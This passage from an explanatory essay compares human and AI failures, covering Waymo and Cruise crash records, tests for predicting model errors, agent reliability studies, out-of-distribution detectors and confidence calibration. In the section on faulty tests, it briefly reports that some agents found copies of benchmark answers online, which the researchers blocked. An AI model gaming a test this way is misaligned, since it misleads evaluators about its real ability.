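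Using rival models only partly solves the problem, since Kelly and colleagues found that these models tend to fail on the same prompts. Choosing models for their diversity helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups chosen this way with other groups of similar ability. On each of the ten benchmarks, the diverse groups gave between 0.2 and 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

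*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes failures due to chance in the training process from failures due to gaps in the data. Training a second model on the same data may correct the first kind but will do little about the second. Suppose one good job applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career, and a developer trains several hiring models on the same 1,000 randomly chosen records. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the records include nobody like that, in which case all the models may reject such people. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%.

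Copies of a model do have one large advantage, because a developer can fix a fault once and send the update to every copy. Knight and Leveson's team had to correct the 45 faults they found in the students' programs one program at a time, and fixing the cosine mistake in one program left it in three others. Retraining people is harder still, because each person has to learn the lesson and remember it. With copies, a developer can also learn about all of them by testing one.

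But copies can also fail at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 delivery drivers has a one in 100 chance of missing work on a given day. About ten will be missing on an average day, and if their reasons are unrelated, more than 25 will almost never be missing at once. A thousand identical driving systems could have the same average but all stop on one day in 100, because a shared fault can halt a whole fleet. A manager can keep 25 spare drivers but not 1,000. So copies suit work where the first few failures do little harm and someone notices them quickly, but where simultaneous failures would be disastrous, the repair may come too late.

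### People and models as each other's backup

A person may be a better backup for a model than a second model, because people and models often fail on different cases. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested this on the kind of photographs people submit as evidence in small disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. They mixed 200 real photographs with 1,200 AI-generated ones and showed them to 136 people and four models. People's results correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while the models' results correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84. Individual human judgements are noisy, which lowers the correlation with people, but the gap is large. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 9.9% if their failures had been independent.

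People and the models also made different types of mistake. People called 36% of the real photographs fake, while the models never did in 800 judgements. An insurer could therefore trust a model that calls a picture fake, and ask people about the rest. But the rest would include the most realistic fakes. The models caught 6% of the pictures from the best image generator. People called 49% of them fake, which isn't much higher than the 36% for real photographs.

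Estimates of how much work a software project will need show a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) reports that, in one set of projects, the errors of different statistical models had an average correlation of 0.92 with each other, but only 0.31 to 0.34 with the errors of human estimators. Averaging two equally accurate, unbiased estimates reduces the typical error by about 2% when the correlation between their errors is 0.92, and by about 18% when it is 0.33.

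These differences are harder to benefit from when someone has to choose one answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares groups of three people, who got 62.5% of questions about AI safety right, with a model that got 65.3%. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models. With a correlation of 0.41, the joint-failure formula predicts that people and a model will both be wrong on about 22% of the questions. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore score about 78%, which is almost exactly what the study found.

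But nobody always knows whether the person or the AI system is right. Giving people help from an AI system changed their accuracy by only a few points, sometimes for the worse. Sending each question to whichever seemed more likely to be right scored only slightly higher than using the better of the two alone. An organisation could instead ask an expert to settle disagreements, but exactly one of the two was right on more than a quarter of the questions, so the expert would have a lot of work. People would also have to answer before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise, automation bias could lead them to repeat its mistakes, and the expert would never see those cases.

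## What does the record of self-driving cars show?

Driving is one of the few jobs in which we can compare human and machine failures over hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary work. Police record human crashes, and US law requires companies that run driverless cars to report crashes to NHTSA. We can therefore check whether driverless cars crash more often than people and whether anyone foresaw how they would fail.

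### How human drivers fail, and what roads do about it

American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, quotes these totals alongside its own crash data. They amount to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would be in a police-reported crash about once in 25 years. The true crash rate is higher, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

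The main causes of fatal crashes are well known. In 2022, about 32% of US road deaths happened in crashes with a drunk driver, 29% in crashes involving speeding, and 8% in crashes involving distraction, with some overlap. Fatigue is harder to count. Police reports mention it in about 2% of deaths, but the AAA Foundation, a road safety charity, estimates that about 18% of fatal crashes involve a drowsy driver.

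Drink-driving limits and graduated licences that keep new drivers off the road at night are meant to prevent these failures. Engineers also design roads assuming that drivers will still fail. When American engineers decide how far ahead a driver must be able to see, they allow 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and react, which is longer than most alert drivers need. Rumble strips warn people who drift out of their lane. A roundabout slows everyone down and turns side-on collisions into glancing ones, and American studies found that replacing ordinary junctions with roundabouts cut injury crashes by around three-quarters.

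*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US road death rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and concludes that existing methods can do little more to lower it. That seems too pessimistic, since Britain, also with human drivers, has a rate of about 0.5. Human crash rates depend on roads, cars and laws as well as drivers, as some of Vance's readers pointed out, and driverless cars benefit from the same roads.

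### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated as if the human figure were exact.

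| Outcome | Waymo | Average human drivers | Reduction | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Another reason the smallest count is the least certain is that Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious. If it can't get the report in time, it lists the crash as "unknown", so the true number may be higher than three.

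The comparison depends on how Waymo calculates the human figure. Waymo uses police-reported crashes and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure to allow for unreported crashes. This favours Waymo only slightly, since the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it. The method can't adjust for time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages.

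Waymo's own researchers developed this method and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the most recent paper, covers the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo has a commercial interest in the result, so outside checks matter.

The best of these is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a reduction of 68%. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere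 from about 60% to 76%.

The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven too little for the figure to be reliable. The institute's figure covers minor crashes as well as harmful ones, which is probably one reason it is less favorable than Waymo's. It isn't completely independent, because the mileage data came from Waymo.

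Robotaxis are also newer than most cars, and newer cars have better brakes and warning systems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human drivers and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the gap. The reinsurance company Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo.

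A more serious complication is that driverless cars often have no passengers who could be injured in a crash. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes from several companies and found that 28% of the more severe ones injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose from 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the original difference.

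But empty cars can't explain why there are fewer crashes. Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did.

Deaths in crashes involving self-driving cars are still too rare to compare with the rate for human drivers. At the 2022 US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. With one death, it would need about 354 million. Waymo has driven more than the first figure but less than the second, and at least one person has died in a crash involving its cars, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo in January 2025. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare its death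 rate with a local one.

All of this evidence concerns one company. Other operators must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Other systems may be far worse. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested.

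### Which crashes are left?

Waymo's cars have fewer crashes of nearly every type than human drivers, but the size of the reduction varies a lot. These are the figures for crashes that injured someone:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
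| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of human drivers' crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. Jang's results suggest this is because driverless cars are usually the ones hit. In the more severe rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit them from behind about eight times for every time they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers as a group, the ratio is one to one, since each crash has one vehicle that hits and one that gets hit.

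If Jang's ratio also holds for Waymo's 88 injury crashes, other vehicles rear-ended a Waymo about 79 times. Average human drivers would have been rear-ended about 85 times. This estimate is rough because Jang's data stop in 2024 and include other companies. But if these cars often surprised the drivers behind them by braking for no apparent reason, we would expect people to rear-end them more than they rear-end each other, and they don't seem to.

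Jang also found that turns across oncoming traffic and single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The typical injury claim for a Waymo will involve another driver hitting it from behind, and an insurer can estimate how many such claims to expect. So we know the ordinary failures of at least one machine driver fairly well. But some of this research relies on written reports from the companies, which need to be used with care. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which damage records showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle.

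### Where the cars are meant to work

Each driverless car has an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, such as particular streets, weather and speeds. A human licence covers almost any public road in any weather, even for someone who has never driven in snow. Waymo can choose cities without much snow, and regulators can add their own limits. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts think these restrictions also limit what can be concluded from the safety data, because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

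This helps developers plan for unfamiliar inputs, since it keeps many of them away from the car. But it describes conditions, and a developer can't list everything that might happen within them. A city street in fine weather can still contain a stopped school bus, dead traffic lights or an injured person under the car. In the incidents below, driverless cars failed in places where their operators had meant them to work.

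### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, knocked her into the path of a driverless car, and drove away. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The car braked hard but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after collisions of that kind, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

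Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, because a car stopped in the road can cause another crash. Cruise's engineers had not allowed for a collision in which the software lost track of a person and moving was the worst thing the car could do. A human driver might not have been able to see her either, but most would have realised that she must still be close to the car.

Cruise's staff discovered the dragging within hours, from the car's own video and data. Regulators took longer to learn what had happened, because Cruise's first accounts omitted the dragging or failed to draw attention to it. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay still after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

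In the recall, Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise thus predicted the rate of a very strange failure, but only after it had occurred. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, so even at the higher rate, they had a roughly 60% chance of never encountering the problem in that distance.

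### School buses

American drivers in both directions must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around a bus letting children off. More cases followed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing in front of it.

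Waymo had anticipated school buses and taught its cars to stop for them, but it did not expect some cars to slow or stop correctly and then set off again too soon. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded many of the violations. The school district uses these cameras to catch human drivers, so they are another safeguard that worked on a machine without being redesigned.

The repair was less successful. Waymo updated the software on every affected car by 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall the next month. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the update. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

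Based on a one-day count by school bus drivers in 2025, American motorists illegally pass stopped school buses an estimated 39 million times a year. Nobody seems to have published the rate of illegal passes per stopped bus for Waymo's cars and human drivers, so we can't say which are worse.

Austin's school police argued that people at least learn from the mistake, since 98% of drivers who get a ticket for it never get another. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most drivers seldom meet a school bus with a camera, and few would get a second ticket even if they had learned nothing. Still, it is fair to ask why Waymo, which can update all its cars at once, apparently went a year without finding a correction that worked.

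### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and stayed there while human drivers steered around them. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo had planned for broken traffic lights. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as American drivers are supposed to, and the company said they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. This worked well when one set of lights failed, but when hundreds failed together, requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and cars were left waiting for replies.

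Each car was behaving reasonably, so tests of a single car at a single junction would not have revealed the problem. Many copies needed the same help at the same time, as with the delivery fleet that stops all at once. Human drivers also get confused at dark junctions, but they don't all depend on one office for permission to proceed. Waymo found the problem when everyone else did, and responded with an update that gives the cars information about wide power cuts so that they can proceed with fewer requests.

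### Closed lanes and police officers

The most recent failures involve freeways, which Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said three had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding up traffic.

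Days later Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One is for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other is for failing to stay stopped when a police officer directs traffic by hand. Waymo has counted 11 entries into closed lanes and says none led to a collision or injury, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

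Roadworks and police officers are common on the road. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, usually because they are drunk, lost or impatient, and cones and flashing arrows are there to stop them. Waymo attributes its cars' mistakes to "unusual circumstances", but other road users can learn little from that explanation about when to expect a mistake.

Waymo had reportedly sent out an update for the problem with police signals, but at the end of November it still had no final fix for the closed lanes. The cars are staying off freeways in the meantime. The main practical advantage of an operational design domain is that a regulator can bar every car from a whole type of road within days, without knowing exactly what is wrong with the software, whereas nobody could do the same with human drivers who are bad at roadworks.

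### The careful and competent driver

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. British law sets a higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That phrase comes from the law on careless driving, where courts ask whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would. The principles must also aim to make roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

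The Act also makes the person in the driving seat generally immune from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself. The company that obtained the approval is responsible instead. Government inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, much as air accident investigators do. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

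Nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, because police don't record how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Waymo has a computer model of such a driver but says that, for the same reason, it can't derive a crash rate from the model. To match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, these drivers would need a rate 82% below the average driver's. If excluding careless drivers halved the human rate, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower.

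The standard is harder to apply to a single incident. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But a careful driver who saw parked cars and children outside a school at drop-off time might have been going more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

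The same fleet could also meet the British standard on its crash rate and fail it on its behaviour in particular situations. Waymo's cars may well have fewer crashes than careful and competent drivers, but a careful and competent driver doesn't stop for a school bus and then drive on while a child is crossing. The Act doesn't specify how far a good overall record can make up for such failures, and leaves that to the safety principles.

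### Does a lower crash rate answer the complaint?

One view is that a low crash rate mostly makes up for failures that are hard to foresee. The crash figures include every crash that injured someone, however strange its cause, so they already count the harm from unforeseen failures. An injury is just as bad when its cause is familiar. Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Unforeseen failures would have to cause another 55 serious crashes to cancel that out, and so far the school bus and closed lane problems have not led to any reported injuries. Insurers and city governments mainly need to know how much harm to expect, and a reliable crash rate is more useful for that than an explanation of each mistake.

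The opposing answer starts with failures that the crash figures leave out, such as a Waymo blocking an ambulance or illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone. People who deal with these cars often need to know what a particular car will do, which can't be predicted from the average crash rate. A bus driver has to decide whether to let children step into the road in front of the car, and a police officer directing traffic needs to know whether it will stay where it is.

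A good record so far also doesn't rule out a day when the whole fleet fails together. San Francisco's power cut was a mild example. A major earthquake would cut the power, damage roads and bring out fire engines all at once, and 271 million miles of normal driving don't show how thousands of driverless cars would behave then.

Waymo doesn't claim that its crash rate is conclusive either. It says the figures measure the effect of its cars after release, and that it decides beforehand whether they are safe enough, using separate tests and a written safety case.

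The first answer seems right about ordinary driving on the streets Waymo already uses, where the evidence is strong. Keeping the cars off those streets because their mistakes are strange would probably lead to more injuries. The answer is much less convincing about emergencies and new types of road. Cities could reduce the risk there without predicting which failure comes next, for example by requiring operators to rehearse a citywide power cut and to give fire crews a way to move a stalled car themselves.

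## Can tests and warning signs show where a machine will fail?

Waymo learned about several of its cars' failures only after they happened in traffic. But machines are much easier than people to test for failures beforehand. A developer can run a model thousands of times and change one detail of the task each time. Nobody can test a person this way, because the person would remember the earlier attempts, while a language model can start every run afresh.

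The extra runs make error rates much easier to estimate than they were for the 14 control room crews. If a model makes no errors in 3,000 independent runs, its error rate is very probably below 1 in 1,000, since a model with that rate would make no errors in 3,000 runs only 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). But this figure applies only to inputs like those in the test, and the argument is about different inputs. A testing method is therefore most useful if its forecasts still hold for kinds of task it has never covered.

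### Predicting errors from a model's training

One way to forecast failures on new tasks is to reason from what developers trained the model to do. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this training would make models more accurate when the task is common on the internet and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with how likely words are.

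"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of them simple. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Accuracy depended less on how likely the input was than on how likely the answer was.

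Rare versions of a task also caused errors. People online often hide text by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, which is over 100 times more common than shifting it 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a 13-place shift. When the same sentence was shifted 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The theory predicts both that GPT-4 will struggle with the rarer cipher and that its wrong answer will be a fluent sentence, even though the mistake looks bizarre.

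The theory is a bit like the HEART tables for human error, in that it lists conditions that make errors more likely but not which answers will be wrong. The researchers looked for tasks that would be difficult for GPT-4, so their percentages don't show how often it failed in ordinary use.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried the theory on a different kind of model, a preview of OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in working through problems step by step. One of the theory's predictions held up well, as o1's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The other held up only in part, because rare versions of tasks caused far less trouble. For example, o1 was right 99.9% of the time when it made acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% for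 the usual first letter. A gap between common and rare versions reappeared only on harder problems, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

Some newer models show similar weaknesses. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), researchers asked models the same questions about original database tables and versions with facts changed to contradict what the models had learned. On the hardest questions, accuracy with the altered tables fell from 43% to 35% for the small Qwen3.5-2B and from 66% to 55% for the larger Qwen3.5-9B. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that 16 models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, where the best score was 84%. This result is weaker support for the theory because the counterintuitive exercises are designed to trigger mistakes that people make too.

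### Rating what a question demands

A list of risky conditions is useful, but a manager deciding whether to give a model a particular job would prefer a probability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Lexin Zhou, the lead author, also led the earlier search for a level of difficulty below which models make no errors.

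They wrote 18 scales for what a question can demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. The puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Each question also got a score for how hard its answer was to guess, since a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by luck.

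The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from those 19 numbers whether the model would get a question right. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the question instead. The table shows the probability that each program ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Random guessing would give 0.5.

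| What the program uses | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The text, using a specially trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The text, using averages of word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings did no better than the language model on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy on new tasks and benchmarks. The program that averaged word meanings looked quite good on familiar tasks but did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, so someone who had tested it only on familiar tasks would have been badly misled.

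The forecasts worked less well on new benchmarks for o1, the strongest model in the study. Their score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. o1 still had a good chance of success at level 5, so the scales didn't clearly separate the tasks it could do from those it couldn't.

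Suppose a person checks the 20% of o1's answers that the program rates riskiest. o1 got about 16% of the questions wrong. If the risk ratings follow bell curves, the checker would see about 62% of the errors with a score of 0.85 and about 41% with a score of 0.71, compared with 20% if they picked answers at random. The forecast is therefore useful even on a new benchmark, though more than half of the errors there would still go unchecked.

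### Running the same task five times

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* takes a more direct approach by repeating tasks and varying their conditions in small ways. The researchers tested 15 models as agents on 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files, and on 26 airline customer service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of dates and data fields, and caused faults such as timeouts in a fifth of the agents' calls to software tools.

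They measured how consistently the agents succeeded or failed with this formula:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0.04 if it succeeds 60% of the time.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists outcome consistencies from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.85 if about three-quarters of its tasks came out the same way on every run and the rest came out the same way in four runs out of five. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80. It usually failed the same tasks on every run, so its failures are easy to predict.

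The researchers conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The consistency scores look slightly more encouraging, since the four most accurate agents scored 0.81 to 0.87 and the others scored 0.80 or less. However, an agent that rarely fails will get a high consistency score almost automatically.

Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, but had more trouble with reworded instructions. Rewording lowered accuracy to between 76% and 96% of its original level, depending on the agent. An employer would probably expect the opposite from a person, who might struggle with a broken computer system but not with "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

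An agent's results on one type of task were a poor guide to its results on the other. For example, rewording did little harm to most leading agents on the airline tasks but noticeably hurt several on the research tasks, where a small misunderstanding can lead an agent to search for the wrong thing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. A company therefore has to test an agent on the company's own work to know how reliable it will be there.

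The tests can also be faulty. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. On the research tasks, some agents found copies of the answers online. The researchers blocked those sites because the copies would have made the agents look better at research than they were.

### Consistent errors and erratic ones

How much repeated testing can reveal depends on whether a model's errors repeat. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting errors into *bias*, the part that is the same on every run, and *variance*, the part that changes from run to run. If a model passes a particular test with probability p, and a failure counts as an error of 1, the split is

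1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The left side is the average error, and the terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. For a single pass-or-fail test, this share equals p, the model's chance of passing. It is 0 for a test that the model always fails and 0.9 for one that it fails one time in ten.

Suppose two models each average 90% on a test of 100 questions. One always fails the same ten questions, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any question on any run. A single run reveals every question the consistent model fails. The erratic model will also fail about ten questions on that run, but it will fail only about one of those ten again on the next. After thousands of runs, a tester will know the erratic model's error rate precisely but still be unable to predict which questions it will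 fail next, because it is equally likely to fail any of them.

But erratic errors are easier to reduce. If the erratic model answers each question five times and the most common answer is used, its error rate falls from 10% to under 1%, provided the runs are independent. The consistent model will give the same ten wrong answers however many times it answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged more of o4-mini's answers to difficult science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change. This remedy is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent can't take back a payment and try again.

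The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was erratic. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question also showed the pattern. Those longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. A supervisor could reasonably treat a high average length as a sign that a question is hard, but would have little reason to assume that an unusually long attempt has gone wrong.

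Larger models in one family made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were, if anything, less consistent. The researchers expect advanced AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, individual failures on long, hard tasks will remain difficult to foresee. However, the models they studied date from 2025, and the newest models can be very consistent on short tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra made few errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, and it repeated most of them on every attempt.

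A program can sometimes predict from a single run of a model how the model would behave in others. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained a program to read one run of a small reasoning model and predict how often the same answer would come up again and how sensitive it would be to changes in the problem. Its sensitivity forecasts had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 with the model's behavior, depending on the type of problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.57 to 0.80 on the same forecasts without special training. Such forecasts could help a supervisor find unstable answers without rerunning every problem, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

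### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Since no test covers every input, engineers also want a warning when an unfamiliar one arrives. An *OOD detector* gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest detectors use the confidence of the classifier they protect. An image classifier gives each category a raw score and then converts these scores into percentages:

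confidence in a category = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all categories

If a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives a picture scores of 5, 1 and 1, its confidence in "cat" is 96%. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2016 that confidence tends to be lower for unfamiliar images and for mistakes, so low confidence is a useful warning. But the formula that turns scores into percentages only compares the categories with each other. A picture of a fox might also get scores of 5, 1 and 1 if it looks much more like a cat than like a dog or a horse. The classifier's confidence would again be 96%, which would give no warning that the animal is unfamiliar.

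Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training examples. The classifier describes each image with a list of numbers, called features, and a basic detector adds up how unusual they are:

distance² = sum of ((feature − training average) / training spread)²

A detector can measure how far an input's features are from the training average. An input that is average on every feature except one, where it is three standard deviations away, has a squared distance of 9. This method works well for images that look nothing like the training set, but it fails when the features don't record the difference that matters. If a classifier has features for fur and long ears but none for the number of ears, the detector will score a rabbit with four ears as normal. It might also flag images from a new camera that has no effect on the classifier's accuracy.

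A more ambitious method is to train a model to estimate how probable each image is, then flag improbable images as unfamiliar. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kinds of images they were trained on. This method would not have flagged the house numbers.

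Detectors of unfamiliar inputs generally work better when those inputs are very different from the training data than when they closely resemble it. Good results on one set of unfamiliar images are therefore a weak guarantee of good results on another. The developer has to choose some unfamiliar examples for testing, and the input that causes an accident may not resemble any of them.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm for 5% of ordinary inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real, so the staff who check them will be looking for something rare, which people do badly. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more of the unfamiliar inputs.

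### Does a model's confidence show when it is wrong?

A colleague who isn't sure of an answer can say so. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes a case in which a machine gave no sign of doubt. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer travelling to a family funeral that he could apply for a discount after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

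To be useful, a model's stated confidence needs both good calibration and *discrimination*, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A model that says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

In the agent study, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. Newer agents were much better calibrated than older ones, and for the best agent on Princeton's tracker, the average gap between confidence and success was about 7 points. The ratings were worse at separating successes from failures. The chance that an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure ranged from 54% to 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The most accurate agent, which completed 80% of its tasks, scored 54%.

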